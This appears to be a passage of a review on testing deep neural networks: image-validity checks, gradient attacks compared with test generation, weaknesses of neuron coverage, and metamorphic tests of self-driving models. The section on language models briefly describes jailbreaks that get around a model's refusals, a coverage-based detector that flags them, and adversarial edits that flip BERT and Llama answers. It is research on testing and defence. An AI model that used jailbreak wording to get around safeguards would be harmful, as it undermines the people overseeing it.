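One way to address these findings is to keep the changes small, as DLFuzz does. People recognised at least 96% of its images on every dataset. Its images also kept their labels on digits and ImageNet, which fits Guo and colleagues' inspection of their 366 images. The 50% label preservation on house numbers is harder to explain, though unclear original photos may be part of the reason. Riccio and Tonella recommend limiting the total distance from the original image, because many small changes can add up even when each one is limited. For generative networks, the equivalent precaution is to keep the latent vector within the range seen in training, which Sinvad does not do.

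Another response is to filter out invalid images. Dola and colleagues built this into the search by adding an autoencoder's score to DeepXplore's objective, so that the search favoured images resembling the training data. The modified search produced 5.6 times as many valid digit images as DeepXplore did with a filter applied afterwards. However, the same autoencoder decided which images counted as valid, so the result does not show that people would consider them valid.

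Filters can be more accurate when people help train them. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) worked with a company that adds artificial snow, fog and rain to photos of power-grid equipment. In some images, the snow hid the equipment so completely that even an expert could not have found a fault. Their validator, HiL-TV, compares each altered photo with its original using 13 measures and passes the results to a small classifier trained on human judgments. When the classifier is unsure, a person decides, and the classifier learns from the answer. HiL-TV averaged 97% accuracy across the company's dataset and a public one, and beat two single-measure validators given the same amount of manual labelling.

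A strict filter can also discard useful tests. DeepJanus generated black-and-white house numbers, unlike anything in the training photos. Of the 76 images on which people agreed, they could read 46, and both validators rejected all 46. Readable but unfamiliar images are worth keeping if the purpose of testing is to find out how a classifier handles inputs its developers did not collect. Researchers disagree about whether all such images are valid tests. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, argue that a cartoon-like picture may be an invalid test even when people can tell what it shows. Its validity presumably depends on whether the classifier will ever be given cartoons.

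### Diffusion models and model judges

Newer tools use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image step by step. Maryam and colleagues compared a diffusion model with an autoencoder and a GAN, a generative network trained to fool a second network that tries to spot artificial images. All three used the same search, and 364 people judged the results. The table covers the larger of two settings for the size of the changes and shows how many reported failures people confirmed as valid images with the original label.

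| Images | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| Small colour photos | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The diffusion model produced by far the most real failures on the small colour photos, and the most on both ImageNet classes. It did worst on digits and house numbers, where only 4 of 95 reported failures were confirmed as real. Labels therefore still need to be checked, even with a more capable generator.

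Weissl and colleagues' tool, HyNeA, attaches a small trainable network to a fixed diffusion model. It adjusts this network until the generated picture changes the classifier's answer, with a penalty for moving far from the starting picture. People judged that 79% of its ImageNet pictures kept their label, compared with 46% for GIFTbench, another diffusion-based tool, and 29% for Mimicry, which uses a GAN. They also rated HyNeA's pictures as more realistic, at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.44 for GIFTbench and 0.39 for Mimicry. These figures come from 20 raters whose agreement was only fair, and from 20 HyNeA pictures and four GIFTbench pictures, so the direction of the difference is more believable than its size.

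Another option is to have a model check the label. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) tests models that answer questions about images, where a change to the picture or the wording can alter the correct answer. Two edits that are harmless separately can also alter it together. Before receiving the tested model's reply, a judge model uses the original question and answer to determine whether the altered version should still have the same answer. The judge confirmed 81.7% of the candidate failures. When people checked samples of the confirmed failures, they agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of them and considered the rest false alarms.

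## How does test generation differ from adversarial attack research?

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to make a network get it wrong. In metamorphic testing terms, it is a follow-up input that fails an invariance test, found by searching for the worst case. Attack researchers find such inputs by following gradients, as DeepXplore does. But they want to know how much damage an opponent could do, while testers want to know where the network will go wrong in use.

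### Opponents and ordinary conditions

Attack research starts from a threat model, which states what the opponent knows and may change. A white-box opponent has the network's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box opponent can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. A malware developer, for example, has a motive to attack and can try again after each rejection. Test generation also covers conditions such as fog, which involve no opponent. The tester usually owns the network and has full access to it, so the difficulty is working out which conditions the network will meet.

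Attack researchers normally limit how much an input can change, so that the correct answer should stay the same. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, call a network locally robust at an input if it gives the same answer to every other input within a set distance. An attack can disprove local robustness by finding one counterexample, but a failed attack does not prove it. Testers often allow much larger changes, such as darkening a whole road, so they need another way to check that the label is still correct.

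Researchers usually score an attack by its success rate, the share of altered inputs that the network gets wrong. Testers count failures too, but they learn little from many variants of the same failure. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, distinguish security testing from functional testing and argue that correct behaviour on ordinary and borderline inputs matters at least as much as resistance to manipulation.

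Test generation and adversarial attack research share some remedies. In adversarial training, developers attack the network during training and train it on the altered inputs with their original labels. Pei and colleagues did something similar when they added DeepXplore's images to the training data. A tester may also trace a failure to mislabelled data or a coding error, which have different remedies.

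### Two gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. As Dong and colleagues write it,

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, c_x))$$

where x is the image, c_x is the class the network gives it, and J is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The gradient ∇_x J has one entry per pixel, and the sign function keeps only whether that entry is positive or negative. Every pixel therefore moves up or down by ε.

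For a small change δ, the loss rises by about Σ g_i δ_i, where g_i is the gradient's entry for pixel i. If no pixel may change by more than ε, this sum is largest when each pixel changes by ε in the direction given by the sign of g_i, which raises the loss by about ε Σ|g_i|. Suppose ε is 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the average size of the entries is 0.02. An average pixel then adds only about 0.002 to the loss, but the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 digit together add about 1.57. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the network's confidence, this lowers a confidence of 98% to about 20%.

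This calculation assumes that the gradient stays the same along the whole step, which is only roughly true. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, give the problem it solves as

$$\max_{\delta} L(h(x+\delta), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

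where h is the network, y is the correct label, L is the loss and ‖δ‖_p is the size of the change. With p = ∞, the size is the largest change to any single pixel. Each step is then

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(h(x_t), y))\big)$$

At each step, projected gradient descent computes a new gradient, moves every pixel by α, and clips any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to that limit (the "projection"). With ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1, a pixel that starts at 0.5 can reach 0.8 in three steps, and a fourth upward step leaves it there. The Carlini-Wagner attack, also common in this literature, trades off the size of the change against its effect on the model's output, looking for a small change that still alters the answer.

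### How close DeepXplore comes

Without the other networks and the neuron term in its objective, DeepXplore is a gradient attack. The objective reduces to −λ1 F_j(x)[c], where F_j(x)[c] is the chosen network's confidence in the seed's class. A gradient attack with the logarithmic loss increases −log F_j(x)[c]. The gradients of these two functions differ only by a positive factor, so they push every pixel in the same direction.

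The full version of DeepXplore takes the expected answer from other networks, whereas an attack needs a label or at least the network's own first answer. DeepXplore also limits the kind of change and leaves the size largely open. When it may only adjust the lighting, it has to move all the pixels together. If half the gradient entries are +0.02 and half are −0.02, brightening the picture achieves nothing at first, while the sign method gets the full 1.57. This is probably much of the reason DeepXplore's changes tend to be visible. DLFuzz makes tiny changes and is much closer to an attack.

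Test generation can produce invalid inputs when the size of the change is not limited. Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the published code of DeepXplore and of DeepTest, the steering study by Tian and colleagues, and found that many driving scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering labels.

### Neuron coverage and code coverage

DeepXplore's objective includes a term for neuron coverage, which a plain adversarial attack lacks. Neuron coverage is modelled on code coverage, which is useful because tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes the corresponding assumption for networks, which is that exploring more of a model's behaviour makes finding errors more likely.

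The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is limited. A line of code does a definite job, but a network's answer depends on many neurons acting together, so pushing one neuron over a threshold once tests very little of the network's behavior. The coverage figure also depends heavily on the threshold. In Pei and colleagues' comparison with code coverage, all 10,000 test digits together reached only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons, depending on the network. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) reports that, with the threshold at zero, two inputs reached 100% coverage on the small digit network LeNet-1, and that further testing still found failures.

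Researchers responded with finer metrics. The tool DeepGauge introduced two that later studies use constantly:

- k-multisection coverage divides the range of outputs each neuron gave on the training data into k sections, and measures the share of sections that the tests reach.
- Boundary coverage measures how often the tests push neurons below or above that range.

### The evidence against coverage

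*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) raised the first serious objection to crediting high coverage for the errors that test generation finds. It argues that adversarial examples lie almost everywhere in the finely divided space that coverage metrics define, while natural inputs are sparse there. A search for misclassifications will therefore find them whatever its coverage, so the errors that researchers had attributed to high coverage were probably due to the search itself.

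Dong and colleagues tested the link between coverage and robustness on a larger scale. They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each in three ways, and retrained each on the results of each attack, which gave 100 models in total. They then computed 25 measures for each model, including eight kinds of coverage and two estimates of robustness, and checked which measures were correlated. Coverage and robustness had only a limited correlation, and improving coverage did not help improve robustness.

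These results did not show whether deliberately raising coverage would make a better set of tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty for uneven activation within a layer to the attacks, so that each attack tried to fool the network and activate idle neurons at the same time. They generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each and calculated 64 correlations between coverage and the attack's success rate, one for each combination of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. Only two were both strong and positive, and 33 were negative. As the weight on the penalty rose from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate fell from 65% to 35%.

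Part of that fall is unsurprising, since a search with two goals will usually do worse at the first. The side effects are more informative. In one experiment, the researchers altered 30 images of each digit to raise coverage by about 40%. Afterwards, 45% of the network's answers were "8". Eights activate more neurons than most other digits, so making other digits look more like eights is an easy way to raise coverage. The altered suite had higher coverage but produced a narrower range of answers from the network. Harel-Canada and colleagues don't call coverage useless, but they warn against maximising it.

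### The replication by Yang and colleagues

*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) directly compared coverage-driven test generation with gradient attacks, both for finding failures and for retraining. Yang and colleagues repeated this work in 2022, adding a larger network and higher-resolution images, for a total of nine models on four datasets. They also made the retraining closer to how developers work in practice.

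Coverage-driven tests again found fewer failures than gradient attacks did. When Yang and colleagues retrained the models, inputs that had raised coverage were no more useful than inputs that had not. This weakens the case for the metric, because keeping only the inputs that raise coverage makes no difference to the repaired model.

Retraining on the failures from either gradient attacks or coverage-driven tests did not repair the failures from the other method. The two methods therefore find different faults. This makes the comparison of counts less decisive, since a method that finds fewer failures may still find some that the other would miss. A tester who has hardened a classifier against projected gradient descent has learned little about how it handles the changes a coverage-driven tool makes, and should keep fresh tests of both kinds to check any repair.

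A coverage-driven tool has a set of changes it can make and a coverage metric for deciding which results to keep, and the changes alone may explain why it finds different faults.

### Does the defence of coverage hold?

One defence of coverage-driven testing is that its tools can rotate or blur an image, and such operations don't fit easily into a method that adjusts each pixel along a gradient. Yan and colleagues gave this as the reason adversarial training failed to repair the failures that coverage-driven tools found. Their explanation seems right, because turning a white digit by a few degrees takes some pixels from black to white, a change of 1, and an attack limited to 0.3 per pixel can't produce the rotated picture.

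Yang and colleagues tested the explanation by restricting the coverage-driven method to differentiable changes, which gradient methods can also make. Adversarial training still did not repair the failures. Rotation and blur therefore do not fully explain the result, and nobody seems to have a full explanation. Testers can rotate images without measuring neurons, so this is a good reason to use a wider range of metamorphic relations but a poor reason to use coverage.

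The other defence of coverage is that it measures the variety of a test suite. Pei and colleagues' experiment with the coverage term suggested this. Kim and colleagues doubt that "variety" has one meaning here. Many noisy copies of 100 images look repetitive to a person but can count as varied when measured by the network's internal activations.

Kim and colleagues also show that neural coverage, a metric published in 2023, can fall when tests are added. It scores a layer by how much its neurons' outputs vary, separately and together. If two tests give one neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The metric's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. With the ±5 tests first, it rises from 25 to 62.5, and with the ±10 tests first, it stays at 100.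 In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order changed the score by up to 10.42%. Neural coverage also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

Researchers still study coverage. Guo, Tao and colleagues found papers on it up to their cut-off of April 2025, eight years after DeepXplore, and they list the connection between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. Even Kim and colleagues want a better metric, one that never falls when tests are added and doesn't depend on the order of the tests.

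### Coverage in language models

Researchers have applied coverage metrics to language models, sometimes for a new purpose. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that neuron coverage differs between normal requests and jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. It also reports that a detector using the models' internal activations told the two apart with 93.61% accuracy. This is a way to monitor a model in use, and it can work even if high coverage doesn't mean good testing.

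Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested older claims that coverage detects faults, using models including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered sets, one with small edits that left the model's answer unchanged and one with attacks that changed it. On average, the attacks added 0.32% more coverage than the harmless edits, though they should have added far more if coverage detected faults. In models of the Llama type, boundary coverage rose by 0.216 with the harmless edits and by 0.221 with the successful attacks. Almost any new text increases coverage, whether or not the model gets it wrong.

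Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a small part of them, and coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks. Kim and colleagues' doubt about what counts as varied also applies to this ranking.

The best result for coverage comes from test generation. Words can't be changed by small fractions as pixel values can, so many tools edit text at random. Ren and colleagues swapped synonyms, changed tenses and repeated words, and used coverage to decide which edited texts to edit again. Random editing changed the model's answer on 1,589 of 10,000 generated texts. Guiding the edits with neuron coverage alone raised this only to 1,604, but using three metrics together raised it to 2,045, 29% more than random editing. Some of these failures may be false alarms,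 since changing a tense can alter whether one sentence follows from another. Random editing is also a weaker baseline than the gradient attacks in Yang and colleagues' study.

Running time grows with the size of the model and the length of its output. Guidance by all three metrics took about 265 seconds on classification tasks and about 7,700 seconds on translation and summarisation. Ren and colleagues also suggest that coverage could help to choose a balanced sample when people can label only a few texts. This use relies only on the link between coverage and variety.

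## What do altered road scenes reveal about driving models?

Testers have altered road scenes and found thousands of cases in which a network steers very differently although the road has not changed. They have also found a fault in self-driving software that its developers confirmed. It is harder to say how many of the steering changes are mistakes, because that depends on how much the tester allows the angle to vary and on whether the altered scene resembles real driving conditions.

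### DeepTest's nine image changes

DeepTest, a tool by Tian and colleagues, alters frames of recorded driving and checks the steering angle a network gives for each one. They ran it on Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three high-ranking entries in a competition held by the online school Udacity.

The tool has nine kinds of change. It adjusts brightness, and it adjusts contrast by multiplying every pixel by the same number. It can also shift, enlarge, slant or rotate the picture, to imitate a camera that sits or points differently. These four changes move pixels by a matrix calculation. Rotation by an angle q, for example, takes the pixel at (x, y) to

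(x cos q − y sin q, x sin q + y cos q)

The other three are blurring, fog and rain, which mix each pixel with its neighbours. Tian and colleagues combined several Adobe Photoshop filters to create the fog and rain.

DeepTest rotated frames by up to 30 degrees and enlarged them by up to six times, well beyond what ordinary driving would produce. It can also combine changes through a search that applies two at random, keeps the image if it raises neuron coverage, and then alters that image again.

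### How far may the angle move?

The simplest relation for a driving network is θ_t = θ_o, where θ_o is the network's steering angle for the original frame and θ_t is its angle for the foggy one. Almost every altered frame would violate this relation, because the network outputs a continuous number and changing the pixels nearly always changes the angle a little. A car can safely tolerate a small change.

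Tian and colleagues therefore set the limit by how accurate the network is on ordinary frames. Each frame i comes with the angle θ̂_i that the human driver chose. MSE_orig, the network's mean squared error on the original frames, is the average squared gap between that angle and the network's own. If θ_ti is the network's angle for the altered version of frame i, that version passes if

$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \, MSE_{orig}$$

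The tester chooses λ, and a larger value makes the relation looser.

Steering angles are scaled so that 1 stands for 25 degrees, the most the steering can turn in this dataset. Chauffeur's published mean squared error is 0.06, so λ = 5 allows a squared error of 0.3, which is an error of about 0.55, or 14 degrees. At λ = 1 the limit is about 6 degrees. Epoch's mean squared error is 0.10, so its limit at λ = 5 is almost 18 degrees. Because the limit grows with a network's own error, the test is easier for less accurate networks.

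The relaxed relation also needs the human driver's steering angle as a label. These labels are easy to collect because the car records them as the person drives, but DeepTest can't use road footage that lacks them.

Strictly, this is no longer a metamorphic relation either, because it never compares the network's two steering angles. Suppose the human drove straight ahead and the network may differ from the human by up to 14 degrees. A network that steers 15 degrees right on both the original and the foggy frame fails, although the fog did not change its steering. A network that steers 12 degrees left on the original and 12 degrees right in the fog passes, although its steering changed by 24 degrees.

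For the simple changes (all except fog, rain and the combined ones), Tian and colleagues added a filter. If DeepTest rotates a picture by 30 degrees, nobody knows what the right angle is without looking at the result. They kept a change at a given setting only if

$$|MSE_{(trans,param)} - MSE_{orig}| \le \epsilon$$

that is, if the network's average error on pictures altered in that way stayed within ε of its average error on the originals. The filter removes many false alarms, but it has an awkward side effect. A brightness setting that made the network steer badly on most frames would also raise the average error, so the filter would discard the setting that exposed the worst weakness.

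### What DeepTest reported

The number of reported errors depends heavily on λ. In this table, the column for simple changes uses ε = 0.03. The filter does not apply to the other three columns.

| λ | Simple changes | Fog | Rain | Combined changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 2 | 6,778 | 6,503 | 2,650 | 1,026 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

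Raising λ from 1 to 5 cuts the number of reports for simple changes by a factor of about 70. Most of the reports removed were probably not worth making, because at λ = 1 even an unaltered frame fails whenever the network's squared error on it is above the network's average. At λ = 5, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 increases the reports for simple changes from 95 to 641.

The fog count falls much more slowly. Of the 4,448 fog reports at λ = 5, Rambo produced 4,112, Chauffeur 201 and Epoch 135. Rambo works on the differences between three consecutive frames, which may partly explain its high count. Chauffeur produced 650 of the 741 rain reports. Rambo's reports in this one kind of artificial fog make up nearly two thirds of the 6,339 errors found at these settings.

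Tian and colleagues checked the reports themselves, without outside reviewers, and judged 130 of the 6,339 (about 2%) to be false. The share was highest for simple changes (27 of 330) and lowest for fog (34 of 4,448). They call the check subjective and approximate. When Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the published code, it turned many scenes completely white, which would leave a driver no way to tell which steering angle is right. The real rate of false alarms is therefore probably higher than 2%, though nobody seems to have measured it with independent drivers.

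### Snow and rain from a generative network

In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replaced DeepTest's filters with a generative network because they found the filtered weather unrealistic. The fog looked to them like a dimmed photo mixed with smoke, and the rain like lines drawn over a dry scene, whereas real rain tends to wet the camera and blur the picture. Filters can't produce snow, because snow changes the road and the roadside trees in different ways. If a network steers wrongly in a scene that no camera would record, it is hard to tell whether the network or the test is at fault.

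DeepRoad uses an existing method called UNIT, which learns to translate between two sets of pictures, such as roads in fine weather and roads in rain. The sets need not show the same roads. This is essential, because nobody has the same drive filmed frame for frame in sunshine and in a snowstorm. UNIT has an autoencoder for each set, made up of an encoder (E₁ or E₂), which produces the latent vector, and a generator (G₁ or G₂), which rebuilds the picture. Both encoders learn to use the same code, so a bend in the sun and the same bend in the rain should get the same vector. A fine-weather frame x then becomes a rainy one by way of

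G₂(E₁(x))

Training imposes two further conditions. Each generator must fool a second network, as in a GAN, which pushes it to make convincing weather. A round trip from fine weather to rain and back must also return the original picture:

x = G₁(E₂(G₂(E₁(x))))

This last condition discourages UNIT from redrawing the road, because it could not then restore the road on the way back.

The fine-weather frames came from Udacity's recordings. The snow and rain frames came from two YouTube videos, 1,000 from a drive in heavy snow and 1,000 from hard rain, so all the generated rain imitates one rainstorm. The researchers removed frames showing windscreen wipers.

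DeepRoad's relation compares the network's two answers directly and uses no human angle. It flags a frame if the angle changes by more than a fixed number of degrees. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested three Udacity networks and counted these violations:

| Weather | Network | More than 10° | More than 20° | More than 30° | More than 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
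| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Rwightman was the steadiest of the three models, although the other two had ranked above it in the competition. Testing on ordinary frames had not revealed this difference in steadiness.

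Autumn's row for rain is odd because the count is the same at every limit, so every angle that moved by more than 10 degrees also moved by more than 40. The steering in this dataset turns at most 25 degrees either way, so a change of over 40 degrees is nearly a swing from one extreme to the other. The researchers suggest that Autumn does badly because it doesn't use earlier frames. The test may also have disrupted Autumn's first step, which estimates how things moved between frames. If the generator draws slightly different rain on each frame, this step could register the flicker as motion. Either way, the thousands of identical failures probably come from a single weakness.

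DeepRoad's weather images look better than DeepTest's, but the evidence that they are realistic is the researchers' own comparison with frames from YouTube videos. The version Zhang, Zhang and colleagues published in September 2018 adds a step that validates input images.

### Stray points in a LiDAR scan

Testers can also alter the data a car gets from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a three-dimensional cloud of points. In early 2018, researchers tested the LiDAR software in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. Apollo uses a map to mark a region of interest, which covers the road and its junctions, and discards the points outside it. A neural network then looks for obstacles among the remaining points.

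The relation follows from Baidu's own description of that filter. Let A be a scan and let A′ be the same scan with a few random points added outside the region of interest. If O and O′ are the sets of obstacles that Apollo finds in the two scans, then

O ⊆ O′

A speck of dust far from the road must not stop the model from detecting a pedestrian on the road. This relation needs no tolerance λ, because the pedestrian is either detected or not, whereas steering varies continuously.

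The researchers drew 1,000 scans at random from Baidu's recorded data and added 10, 100 or 1,000 points to each. Apollo found fewer obstacles than before in 27 of the 1,000 scans with 10 added points, in 121 with 100 points and in 335 with 1,000. A scan normally holds more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was under 1% of the total. In one case, Apollo stopped detecting a pedestrian after the researchers added 10 points outside the region.

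These rates of 2.7%, 12.1% and 33.5% may slightly understate how often the relation was violated. The researchers compared only the number of obstacles, so they would have missed a scan in which one obstacle vanished and a false one appeared. However, they did not test the parts of Apollo that track obstacles from one scan to the next, which might compensate for an obstacle missing from a single scan.

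The researchers reported the fault to Baidu on March 10, 2018. Eight days later, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The day after the crash, Baidu's team replied to the researchers, confirmed that the error could happen, and suggested training the network further on altered data.

The researchers had no access to Uber's software and do not claim that the Apollo fault caused the crash. But they note that Apollo used the same type of LiDAR as the Uber car, and that the LiDAR's maker had said the sensor could see Herzberg clearly. The Apollo test showed that real driving software could misread good LiDAR data and miss a person.

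The crash investigation later found a different failure. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), found that Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the end, but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The design also ruled out emergency braking to soften a crash and relied on the human operator, who was looking at her phone. *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, adds that the software could classify an object as a pedestrian only if it was near a crosswalk. Adding stray points to a scan would not have exposed that. A more relevant relation might have moved the same pedestrian away from a crosswalk and required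 the system to keep recognising her.

### Relations from traffic rules

DeepTest and DeepRoad check that the car does the same thing in the altered scene. Many traffic rules instead require the car to behave differently when the scene changes, so they can be used to create directional tests. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn such rules into metamorphic relations automatically.

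AutoMT starts from 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules. Three language models each rewrite a rule as a metamorphic relation, which specifies a road type, a change to the scene and the behaviour expected of the car. For example, a rule about stopping at red lights becomes a relation that says the car should slow down if it approaches an intersection and the tester adds a red light at the roadside. AutoMT scores the candidates and keeps the best one for each rule. A model that can read images then describes a recorded scene, AutoMT picks a relation that suits it, and image generators make the change and produce a short video.

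Three experts in metamorphic testing agreed with more than 93% of the relations in each region. They objected to relations that hold only in some situations. For instance, adding a 50 km/h sign should not slow a car already driving at 40 km/h. Liang and colleagues reply that AutoMT selects scenes where the relation applies.

Making the altered images was harder than writing the relations. Only 41% of the German and 48% of the Californian test cases passed AutoMT's automatic checks, mostly because the edited image did not show the requested change. With nine relations written by people, the same image tools had a higher pass rate in Germany (50%) and a lower one in California (39%).

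Liang and colleagues ran the valid cases on six driving networks that predict speed and steering. AutoMT's relations produced violations in 9% to 28% of cases, depending on the network and region, compared with 5% to 16% for the nine handwritten relations. AutoMT had the higher rate for every network in both regions, probably because it made 46 kinds of change while the handwritten relations made only nine.

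A higher violation rate is only an advantage if the violations are real, so Liang and colleagues showed 118 cases to 15 licensed drivers. The drivers rated the videos' realism at 3.61 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, and 64.5% of the cases scored above neutral. Agreement between raters was fair, at 0.27. Some drivers complained that trees disappeared to make room for pedestrians and that some videos looked blurry.

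The same drivers judged whether each network's response was reasonable. This table gives shares of all cases:

| | Drivers saw a problem | Drivers saw no problem |
|---|---|---|
| Relation violated | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Relation satisfied | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The drivers' judgments matched the relations' results in 66.2% of cases. Liang and colleagues take this as strong evidence that AutoMT finds real safety problems, but chance would produce about 50% agreement, given how often the drivers and the relations each flagged a problem. The drivers found nothing wrong in a third of the reported violations. The relations also missed about 39% of the responses that the drivers considered unsafe. In one such case, a network slowed for an added red light, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected it to stop.

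AutoMT checks each case separately and does not use violations to choose the next case. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) argues that driving tests commonly work this way and that metamorphic checks should help guide the search for further failures.

### Is snow the same road?

Testers disagree on what a car should do in snow. DeepRoad's tests require roughly the same steering angle as without snow. AutoMT's tests require the car to slow down. When one network kept its speed after snow was added, AutoMT reported a violation, but the drivers rejected it. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) leaves snow out of its 52 conditions because a slippery road may call for a different steering angle even if its shape is the same.

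*A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) presents a framework based on a digital twin, a virtual copy of a real system, in this case a car and its surroundings. The framework uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to redraw camera images by changing the background, adding snow or narrowing the lane. The driving network's output should stay within a set tolerance after each change. The researchers tested whether violations of this tolerance could predict crashes, using crashes recorded in Udacity's driving simulator.

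The snow relation did best, flagging 141 of 196 crash cases, while DeepRoad's method flagged 44. Of the snow relation's alarms, 66% were crash cases, against 15% for DeepRoad. This second comparison is unfair because Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique scored their own method on 480 cases without a crash and DeepRoad on 3,901. The snow relation raised a false alarm in 15% of its 480 cases, more than twice DeepRoad's rate of 6.4%. At a 15% rate on 3,901 cases, it would raise about 585 false alarms, and only 19% of all its alarms would be crash cases.

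### Do more realistic scenes find more failures?

More realistic images do not necessarily expose more failures. Baresi and colleagues compared three ways of altering simulator images with diffusion models. The first follows a written instruction such as "change season to autumn". The second keeps the road's pixels and redraws everything else, and the third does the same and then blends the result together. People rated the images made from instructions as the least realistic, yet those images exposed the most failures in four driving networks.

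Baresi and colleagues suggest that unrealistic images may mislead a network even when the road keeps its shape, and that these images were further from the training data. Both explanations are plausible, and either would mean that a tester should not choose an image generator by how many failures it produces. AutoMT changes the weather with the same instruction-following model, InstructPix2Pix, so some of its violations may have the same cause.

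Unrealistic images seem to be less of a problem for training. Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch on frames with artificial fog and rain, and its mean squared error on other frames with the same artificial fog fell from 0.18 to 0.10. This result alone doesn't show that Epoch would do better in real fog.

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested a retrained steering network on a real road. They retrained it on frames altered with about 40 kinds of image effect, many of them simple and not very lifelike. They then drove a Volkswagen Passat with the original and the retrained network, three times each in four conditions: a wet road, mud on the windscreen, sun glare, and raindrops on the glass. The retrained network completed all 12 runs, and the original completed one. Both networks completed all their runs in normal conditions.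 The tests used one car on the 450-metre street where the training data had been recorded, so the gain may be smaller on roads the network has never seen.

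## Does a wrong answer on one image mean an unsafe drive?

DeepTest and DeepRoad test a steering network offline, scoring it one camera frame at a time on recorded images that its outputs do not affect. In closed-loop testing, the network controls a real or simulated car, so each steering angle it outputs affects what the camera sees next. The two kinds of test often give different results. A network can make only small errors on every image and still drive out of its lane, and a driving system can miss an obstacle in several frames and still finish the trip safely.

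### How a one-degree error becomes a lane departure

Suppose a network always steers 1 degree too far to the right on a straight road at 30 km/h. The tester compares its steering angle in each frame of a recording with that of a human driver, who kept the car in the middle of the lane, and finds an error of 1 degree every time. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) treats an average error below 2.5 degrees as acceptable, so this network passes.

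In a closed loop, the error moves the car. If the front wheels stay turned by a small angle δ, the car drifts sideways in t seconds by roughly

$$y \approx \frac{v^2\,\delta\,t^2}{2L}$$

where v is its speed, L is the distance between its axles, and δ is in radians. With L = 2.8 metres and δ = 1 degree, the drift is 0.2 metres after one second, 0.9 after two and 1.9 after three. It grows with the square of the time because the car also turns further away from the direction of the road. A car 1.6 metres wide in a lane 3.6 metres wide has 1 metre to spare on each side, so it crosses the line after little more than two seconds.

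The calculation assumes that the network keeps making the same error as the car moves sideways. A better network would detect that the car was off centre and steer back. Offline testing reveals little about whether a network would do this, because the human driver in the recording seldom left the centre.

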